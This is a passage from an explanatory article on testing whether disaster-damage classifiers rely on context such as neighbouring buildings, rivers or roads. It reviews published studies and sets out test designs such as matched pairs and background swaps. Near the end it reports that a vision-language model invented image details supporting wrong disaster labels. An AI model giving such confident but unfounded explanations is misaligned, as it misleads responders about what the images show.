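The average favours "no damage", while the product favours "damaged", because the tight-crop expert gives "no damage" a probability near zero. The product lets one confident expert almost rule out an answer, which is useful if that expert is right. If the damage isn't visible on the building, though, the expert can rule out the correct answer.

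Adding the two experts cut the share of moved intact buildings that the seven networks wrongly classified as damaged from 73–87 per cent to 27–44 per cent. It raised the share of moved damaged buildings that they correctly classified from 11–23 per cent to 42–54 per cent. The combined systems relied much less on the neighbours but still missed about half of the moved damaged buildings. This test also resembles the training of the swap-trained expert, which used pictures with exchanged surroundings.

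Real buildings are a stricter test, and they produced smaller gains. The average of the two rates for isolated buildings rose by 2.6 to 6.6 percentage points, and macro-F1 rose by 0.003 to 0.021. Most of the improvement came from intact buildings on damaged streets. Detection of isolated damage rose from 50 to 59 per cent for one version of ChangeOS, but hardly changed for several networks and fell slightly for three. This fits the tight-crop result, in which evidence from the building alone had not improved detection.

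The researchers tested whether adding any two networks would help as much as adding the two experts. An ordinary wide-crop network had a macro-F1 of 0.785 and averaged 0.669 on isolated buildings. Adding two more ordinary networks raised its macro-F1 to 0.799, slightly more than adding the experts did. But the average on isolated buildings rose only to 0.674, compared with 0.701 with the experts. Combining networks therefore explains the higher macro-F1 but not the improvement on isolated buildings, which comes from the design of the experts.

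For floods, the system uses only the existing network, without the experts. Without this rule, the experts lowered the flood score of five of the nine networks, by up to 0.04. The system therefore needs the type of disaster as an input, along with an outline of every building. It also barely helps find isolated damage in radar images. On BRIGHT, a dataset that pairs an ordinary image from before a disaster with a radar image from after it, five further networks detected 8 to 12 per cent of the isolated damaged buildings on their own and 7 to 11 per cent with the experts.

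### Why training on composites did not carry over

Melamed and colleagues had proposed the simpler remedy of training on the composites themselves. Guo and colleagues tried this on the ordinary wide-crop network, which then found most of the pasted buildings in test composites. On real buildings, however, the share of isolated damaged buildings it detected rose only from 58.4 to 60.7 per cent, while the share of isolated intact ones it recognised fell from 75.4 to 72.6 per cent. Macro-F1 fell from 0.785 to 0.773.

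This result can be reconciled with the improvement that Melamed and colleagues saw on 45 real isolated damaged buildings. The earlier test included no intact buildings on ruined streets, so it could not reveal the new false alarms there. The fourth-placed contest entry had also started from a detection rate of zero on those 45 buildings, which left far more room for improvement than a starting rate of 58 per cent.

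The composites are also narrow. The 5,287 in the training part of xFBD come from only 76 images of Palu, and 4,747 show a destroyed building. None shows an intact building among damaged ones. Swap training covers both directions and uses buildings from all the disasters in the training set, which may be why it transferred better.

### İslahiye after the earthquake of 2023

The last test took place in İslahiye, a town in southern Turkey that the earthquakes of 6 February 2023 badly damaged. It suits the question because damage there often varied from one building to the next. Good Morning America's *Satellite photos reveal extensive Turkey earthquake damage* (2023) reported that some tall buildings in İslahiye and nearby Nurdağı collapsed while others withstood the shaking. Of the 176 damaged or destroyed buildings that Guo and colleagues scored, 43 per cent stood among intact neighbours,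 compared with 10 per cent in xBD's non-flood events.

It was also a held-out event for every network and expert. The researchers used a satellite image from December 2022 and one from the day after the earthquakes, and scored 2,496 buildings as intact, damaged or destroyed. They tested three of the nine networks.

| Network | Macro-F1 alone | Macro-F1 with the experts | Destroyed buildings recognised alone | Destroyed buildings recognised with the experts |
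|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChangeOS (ResNet-101) | 0.346 | 0.491 | 1% | 32% |
| MambaBDA | 0.481 | 0.517 | 32% | 41% |
| xView2 winner | 0.467 | 0.515 | 31% | 42% |

ChangeOS had a macro-F1 of 0.807 on xBD, but on its own it marked almost the whole town as intact. The experts improved all three networks, but even the best combination missed more than half of the destroyed buildings. The buildings and images in a new town also differ from those in training, so reliance on neighbours can only be part of the problem.

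On the outskirts, the surroundings caused false alarms even with no damage nearby. Snow had changed the ground around 38 intact buildings between the two images. MambaBDA classified 11 of them as damaged, the xView2 winner 3 and ChangeOS 4. With the experts, which rely more on the building itself, the false alarms fell to 2, 1 and 1 respectively. MambaBDA's average damage probability for these buildings was 0.77, compared with 0.30 to 0.36 for the experts.

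Snow is a clearer example of a misleading cue than a damaged neighbour, because fresh snow is unrelated to whether an earthquake has cracked a wall. But the researchers picked this area to illustrate false alarms, and it contains only 38 buildings, so we can't tell from the counts how often snow causes these networks to make errors elsewhere.

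## Designing a test for a road or river cue

Suppose a company offers an emergency office a classifier that labels drone photographs "flood" or "no flood". It is 90 per cent accurate, and when it correctly labels a flood, the heatmap usually highlights a river. The office can't retrain the network or look inside it, but it can test whether a river alone is enough to produce the label "flood" by running the classifier on any photographs it chooses.

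### What "flood" means

The office should start by writing down what the label means, because that meaning may include the river. If "flood" means water on land that is normally dry, a river within its banks is context. If it means a district under a flood warning, a high river is part of the evidence. If the developers took their labels from captions, "flood" may only mean that the picture accompanied a news report about a flood. In xBD, the damage grade takes into account water around a house, so Guo and colleagues left floods out when they moved buildings into new neighbourhoods.

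Here, "flood" means water on normally dry land. Some photographs are still hard to label, such as those of a meadow that floods every winter. Two people should label the test photographs without seeing the classifier's answers, and the office should score the photographs they disagree on as a separate group.

### Four groups of photographs

The office collects 2,000 photographs and sorts them into four groups by whether they show a flood and whether they show a river. The table gives the share of correct answers in each group for three invented classifiers. The first flags any photograph that shows a river, and the second flags any that shows a river or a flood. The third recognises floods and is right 90 per cent of the time in every group.

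| Group | Photographs | Any river | Any river or any flood | Floods, 90% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood and river | 900 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Flood without river | 100 | 0% | 100% | 90% |
| River without flood | 100 | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| Neither | 900 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| All | 2,000 | 90% | 95% | 90% |

Overall accuracy can't distinguish the river detector from the flood detector. The middle classifier even has the highest accuracy, although it gives a false alarm at every calm river. The office also needs both small groups, because floods without rivers would not have revealed the middle classifier's false alarms.

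With only 100 photographs in a group, the scores are imprecise. If the classifier gets 90 of 100 calm rivers right, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 83 to 94 per cent, compared with 88 to 92 per cent for 810 out of 900. A classifier that labels every river a disaster would still stand out, because it would get none of the 100 calm rivers right, and that score is compatible with a true rate of at most about 4 per cent. Partial reliance on rivers is harder to establish. If a classifier scores 90 per cent on the 900 photographs with neither a river nor a disaster and 80 per cent on the 100 calm rivers, the interval for the 10-point gap is roughly 2 to 18 points.

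These intervals assume 100 unrelated photographs. If the office took ten pictures of each of ten rivers, the classifier would probably get most pictures of a given river right or most of them wrong. If the correlation between results for the same river is 0.5, the 100 photographs give only as much information as about 18 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 6 to 14 points. Photographing more rivers is therefore better than taking more pictures of each.

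Real classifiers do show this kind of gap. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) reports results on Waterbirds, a benchmark of land birds and water birds pasted onto pictures of land or water. The training set has 3,498 land birds on land and 1,057 water birds on water, but only 184 land birds on water and 56 water birds on land. An ordinary network was 93.6 per cent accurate overall and 74.9 per cent accurate in its worst group. When the network was trained without the two rare groups, its accuracy in the worst group fell to 33.4 per cent.

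A network can also find the right object but use the scene to decide what it is. Achara, Yahathugoda and colleagues (2026), in *Right Regions, Wrong Labels*, trained networks to outline the birds in such pictures and name their type. With balanced training groups, one network gave the wrong type to 5.7 per cent of the bird pixels and mistook 2.6 per cent for background. When bird and scene matched in 95 per cent of the training pictures, the share given the wrong type rose to 12.6 per cent, while the share mistaken for background rose only to 4.0 per cent. By analogy, a flood network could outline the water perfectly and produce an excellent heatmap, yet use the surroundings to decide whether to call it a flood.

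Group scores alone don't show why the classifier fails. It may fail on the calm rivers because those pictures come from a different drone or season than the others. Four further tests help to narrow down the cause.

| Test | Result in favour of direct evidence | Result in favour of context | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs: the same river before and during a flood | "Flood" only for the later picture | "Flood" for both | Season, light or camera also changed |
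| Background only: all floodwater covered | No better than always giving the commonest answer | Clearly better than that | Leftover floodwater, or inputs unlike any real photograph |
| Background swap: river and floodwater exchanged between scenes | The answer follows the floodwater | The answer follows the river | Seams and impossible landscapes |
| Held-out event | High scores in all four groups | Errors mainly on calm rivers and on floods without rivers | New terrain, camera or type of damage |

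### The same river before and during a flood

Matched pairs hold the river, the bridge and the houses constant while the water rises. Suppose the office has 100 pairs and gets these answers:

| Answer before the flood | Answer during the flood | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| No flood | Flood | 12 |
| Flood | Flood | 78 |
| No flood | No flood | 8 |
| Flood | No flood | 2 |

The classifier detected 90 of the 100 floods but also reported a flood at 80 of the same rivers on dry days, so it is close to a river detector. The office should record the probabilities as well as the labels. A classifier that gives a flood probability of 0.70 before the flood and 0.99 during it labels both cases "flood", even though it responds to the extra water. A higher alarm threshold might be enough to fix this.

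Leaves, shadows and water colour change with the season, so the classifier's answer can change just because the two pictures in a pair were taken on different dates. This could have happened with the street-view pictures from Florida. Pairs of pictures from two dry days show how much the answer varies without a flood. Pictures of nearby places that stayed dry, taken on the same two days as the flood pair, show the effect of the date itself. If the average flood probability rises from 0.30 to 0.90 at the flooded sites and from 0.30 to 0.50 at the dry ones, the flood probably accounts for about 0.40 of the 0.60 rise.

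If the earlier pictures always show clear, low water, a classifier that only detects brown water will pass the test. Some of them should therefore show a muddy river just below the top of its banks.

### Only the background

In a background-only test, a person outlines and covers all the floodwater, leaving the river channel, houses and hills visible. The person decides what counts as direct evidence of a flood, whereas a deletion test covers whatever the heatmap highlights. If the classifier can still tell flood pictures from dry ones after the floodwater is covered, it can use context. The tester should also cover areas of the same shape in the dry pictures, because otherwise the classifier could identify floods by the patches.

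Dalal, Okonoda and colleagues (*Evaluating Contextual Bias in CNN Image Classification*, 2026) tried a simpler version on eight collections of plant images, most of them for recognising weeds or crop diseases. They trained four kinds of network on whole images, then cut five patches of 20 by 20 pixels from each test image, four from the corners and one from the centre, and had the networks classify the enlarged patches. On six of the eight collections, the networks scored above chance, which the researchers defined as one divided by the number of classes.

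| Collection | Classes | Chance | Whole images | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeedCrop | 2 | 50.0% | 92.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepWeeds | 9 | 11.1% | 68.1% | 51.7% |
| OpenSprayer | 2 | 50.0% | 93.4% | 70.2% |
| Cassava | 5 | 20.0% | 71.3% | 33.6% |
| PlantVillage | 15 | 6.7% | 87.5% | 12.9% |
| PlantDoc | 27 | 3.7% | 44.0% | 3.7% |

Class imbalance can make the networks seem to need almost nothing of the plant to classify WeedCrop images. If nine out of ten images belong to one class, a network that gives the same answer for every patch is 90 per cent accurate. Dalal and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the same number of images from each class. Two of the four networks then scored almost exactly 50 per cent on WeedCrop, and their precision averaged 25 per cent across the two classes. A network that always gives the same answer would get these figures, since its precision is 50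 per cent for one class and zero for the other. The other two networks still used some information from the patches.

After balancing, the apparent use of context almost disappeared on DeepWeeds but remained for all four networks on OpenSprayer. OpenSprayer is therefore the study's best evidence for reliance on context, and its pictures, taken from an aerial or spraying platform, are also the closest to drone photographs. Even in OpenSprayer, a patch may contain part of a weed, so Dalal and colleagues call the patches "background-dominated" instead of pure background.

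The flood test should either use balanced classes or compare its result with the share of images in the most common class. Balancing can leave few images. WeedCrop's test set has about 560, so if one class makes up 90% of them, the balanced version has just over 100.

Training a new network on backgrounds such as riverbanks and roofs would show the office whether the collection contains a shortcut, but not whether the company's classifier uses it. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, cite an experiment in which a model trained on only eight background pixels per PlantVillage image reached 49 per cent accuracy, compared with 2.6 per cent for guessing. The backgrounds in that collection therefore contain a strong cue. Yet the networks trained on whole PlantVillage images reached only 12.9 per cent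 on patches. They may have relied mostly on the leaves, or the enlarged patches may have differed too much from whole images for them to use the cue.

A low score on backgrounds doesn't prove that a classifier ignores rivers. It might report a flood only when an image shows both a river and brown water, and the test removes the brown water.

### Exchanging the backgrounds

In a background swap, the office puts a flooded street into a scene without a river, and a dry street into a scene with one. A classifier that detects floods should label only the first image as flooded, while one that detects rivers should label only the second. As with the relocated buildings, the office also needs swaps that keep the same combination of street condition and background, such as moving a flooded street from one river town to another, to measure the effect of the editing.

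Floodwater is hard to cut out of a photo because, unlike a bird or a house, it has no clear outline. It runs into the river, reflects the sky and surrounds everything in the scene. It also has to lie level, so a flooded street pasted halfway up a hillside is physically impossible, and a classifier's odd output on such an image is weak evidence about the cues it uses. Photos of flat towns with a separate river at the edge of the frame are the easiest to edit convincingly.

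Roder and Schweighofer swap the backgrounds behind birds to train networks rather than to test them. People roughly marked the birds in 287 training images as blocks on a grid. A small network learned from these marks to separate birds from backgrounds in the rest of the training set, and an inpainting program filled the holes left in the backgrounds. The researchers then trained the classifier on randomly recombined birds and backgrounds. When the training set contained no land birds on water and no water birds on land, their method's worst-group accuracy was 13.1 points higher than that of the next-best method, which reached 79.1 per cent.

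Two of their checks are useful for editing flood pictures. Filling the holes with the average colour of the image worked almost as well as realistic inpainting. Masks that missed parts of the bird did much more harm than masks that covered too much around it, presumably because pieces of bird stayed in the backgrounds. An office that cuts out floodwater should therefore cut out too much rather than too little, since a submerged garden left in the "dry" background would spoil the comparison.

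They also tried heavier random changes, such as blending pictures and altering their colours. Without the rare groups, accuracy in the worst group fell from 33.4 to 15.9 per cent. So the test is still worth running even if a developer says the training images were randomly recoloured.

### A disaster the classifier has never seen

For this test, the office has to ask the company which floods it used in training, then run the classifier on a different flood. A good result shows that the classifier doesn't only recognise particular streets or survey flights. It could still be using the river shortcut, because rivers look much alike everywhere. If the new flood's photographs had the same mix as the 2,000 above, a pure river detector would again score 90 per cent, so the office also has to sort the new photographs into the same four groups.

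A bad result is just as easy to misread. A good example is a 2026 contest built on BRIGHT, the dataset with radar images from after each disaster, reported in *Advancing All-Weather Building Damage Mapping to the Instance Level* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). Entries were scored by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards finding each building, outlining it closely and grading its damage correctly. The team that led on hidden images from familiar disasters scored 0.513 on those images, but 0.069 on two new disasters, a wildfire in California and a hurricane in Jamaica. The other leading teams lost 70 to 86 per cent of their scores, and the best result on the new disasters was 0.182.

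The large drop in performance doesn't identify which cues the classifier used. Most buildings in the wildfire test were destroyed, while most in the hurricane test were damaged but standing. Pixel values in both tests also differed from those in the training images. A classifier that used only the building itself to judge damage could fail under these conditions.

Separate scores for finding buildings and grading their damage narrow the problem down a little. *Improved MambdaBDA Framework for Robust Building Damage Assessment Across Disaster Domains* (2026) includes a baseline network trained on xBD and tested on Hurricane Ida and the earthquake in Turkey. Its F1 score for finding buildings was 89 per cent on Ida and 84 per cent on the earthquake, but its score for grading damage was only 20 per cent on Ida and 0.02 per cent on the earthquake. The last figure exaggerates the failure because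 it appears to be the harmonic mean of the scores for the four damage grades, which drops to almost nothing if a single grade fails. The network scored 97 per cent for intact buildings and 18 per cent for destroyed ones, but zero for minor damage.

Gerard, Borne-Pons and Sullivan (2024), in *A simple, strong baseline for building damage detection on the xBD dataset*, re-split xBD so that no test disaster appeared in training, as some had in the xView2 contest. They had to check locations as well as event names, because two of the named events were the same Californian fire. On the new split, the xView2 winner's score fell by roughly 20 per cent for minor damage and 50 per cent for major damage, but by only a few points for intact and destroyed buildings. A simplified version of the network had the same weakness, so the winner's elaborate tuning was not the cause.

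Gerard and colleagues suspect that uneven labels contributed. More than half of the building pixels from Hurricane Matthew are labelled "minor damage", which is not true of the other hurricanes or the tornadoes. But they found no strong association between how badly networks did on an event and how far its mix of grades was from the training mix. The two most affected grades are also the least clearly separated on xBD's damage scale. These findings don't show how much the networks relied on neighbouring buildings or other context.

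Later papers use "unseen" in different senses. *Beyond Static Semantics* (2026) uses xBD's ordinary split and acknowledges that this doesn't measure strict generalisation across disasters. Hasan and Yeum give their network the held-out event's disaster type as an input. *Bridging Transferability and Discriminability via Positive-Unlabeled Domain Adaptation for Building Damage Mapping* (2026) tests at two levels of difficulty. The first uses a wildfire and an eruption, with other disasters of those types included in training. The second uses the tornado in Joplin, Missouri, with all other tornadoes removed from training. The emergency office should ask for both kinds of test, since a classifier trained on river floods may not have been trained on coastal ones.

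### If the heat falls on a road

For a landslide detector, the label should mean that the slope has already failed. A road cut may have contributed to the failure, but it isn't part of the label. If the model is supposed to map future risk instead, sensitivity to roads may be correct, and these tests don't apply. For a detector, the four groups are landslides with and without a road, and intact slopes with and without one. Landslide records tend to over-represent places near roads, so the landslides without roads have to come from a systematic search of images, not from a list of repairs.

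| Test | What changes for roads and landslides |
|---|---|
| Matched pairs | The same road cut before and after it failed, plus intact slopes before and after someone built a road |
| Background only | Cover the scar and all the debris, including debris on the carriageway |
| Background swap | Paint out the road below a scar, or add a road below an intact slope |
| Held-out event | Choose a region where researchers mapped the landslides independently of the road service |

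The matched pairs need to include new roads, because a detector that only responds to newly bare ground would fail on them but pass a test with only old roads. Old roads test for the opposite fault, which is raising an alarm at any road on a steep slope.

Swaps are harder for landslides than for floods, because debris runs downhill and a scar looks false if it is pasted onto a gentler slope or lit from the wrong side. Painting out the road is usually easier than moving the landslide, provided that no debris lies on the road. If the detector then misses a scar it had found before, it needed the road. The office should paint out an equally long strip of forest elsewhere as a control.

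For rivers at the foot of a landslide, the test also needs pictures of floods that left bare gravel but caused no landslide. Without them, the test would not distinguish a classifier that detects fresh gravel from one that detects landslide debris.

### When the model explains itself in words

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, can give reasons for a label. A reason such as "brown water covers the street" is much more specific than a red patch on a heatmap, but it may be false. Even if it is true, it may not be why the model chose the label.

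*DisasterAgent* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows several failures of Qwen3.5-27B, a general-purpose model. Given satellite images of a place before and after a tsunami, the model called the event a landslide and described slope-related movements of soil and rock that the images did not support. It labelled an explosion a tsunami and added shoreline erosion to its description. In a picture of a burnt hillside, it reported a mudslide with thick layers of sediment on the road. In each case, the details fitted the wrong label better than they fitted the image. One interpretation is that the model chose the disaster type first and then added details that usually go with it. The researchers selected these cases to show the advantage of their own system, but the model was also only 70 per cent accurate at naming the type of disaster across the whole benchmark.

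The DisasterAgent system has the same model write its report with the help of specialised image networks. It links statements to outlined regions, and the model then checks each claim against the images. In one flood, the outlined water grew from 79,039 to 173,648 pixels, supporting the claim that it expanded to about 2.2 times its earlier extent. A reader can check such a claim, which would be false on a day without flooding. Accuracy at naming the disaster rose to 95 per cent.

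That gain comes mainly from the added networks, since two other systems with the same tools also reached about 95 per cent. One of the tools is a classifier that names the type of disaster. Readers can use the links to check the report's claims about roads and water, but the links don't show which cues the classifier used. If the classifier relied on rivers, DisasterAgent could still add an accurate, well-referenced description of the river.

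In *Decoding the Disaster*, Yin, Deuser and colleagues (2026) ask vision-language models to grade damage in photographs taken on the ground. The models score six visible signs of damage, choose an overall grade and give a brief reason. Their answers are compared with annotations that experts have verified. Agreement with experts is good evidence that a description is accurate, but it can't establish that the grade depended on what the model described.

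Researchers have applied the four-group test to vision-language models, but on birds and dogs. Roder and Schweighofer scored the models' labels but not the reasons for them. Qwen3-VL was 86.5 per cent accurate on Waterbirds and 70.6 per cent in its worst group, even with a prompt telling it to ignore the background. It did significantly worse without that instruction. CLIP, an older model that matches images to short texts, was 60.0 per cent accurate overall and 31.5 per cent in its worst group. On dog breeds in unusual settings, both models often did better than networks trained for the task, perhaps because they had seen so many pictures of dogs.

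Li and colleagues compared their disaster reports with reference descriptions but did not test with swapped backgrounds or matched pairs. Matched pairs would be easy to add because DisasterAgent takes one image from before a disaster and one from after. A tester could give it two pictures of the same river from two dry days. If it reports a flood and describes submerged fields, both the label and the reason are wrong. The prompt should allow the answer that nothing happened, because a request to describe the disaster implies that there was one.
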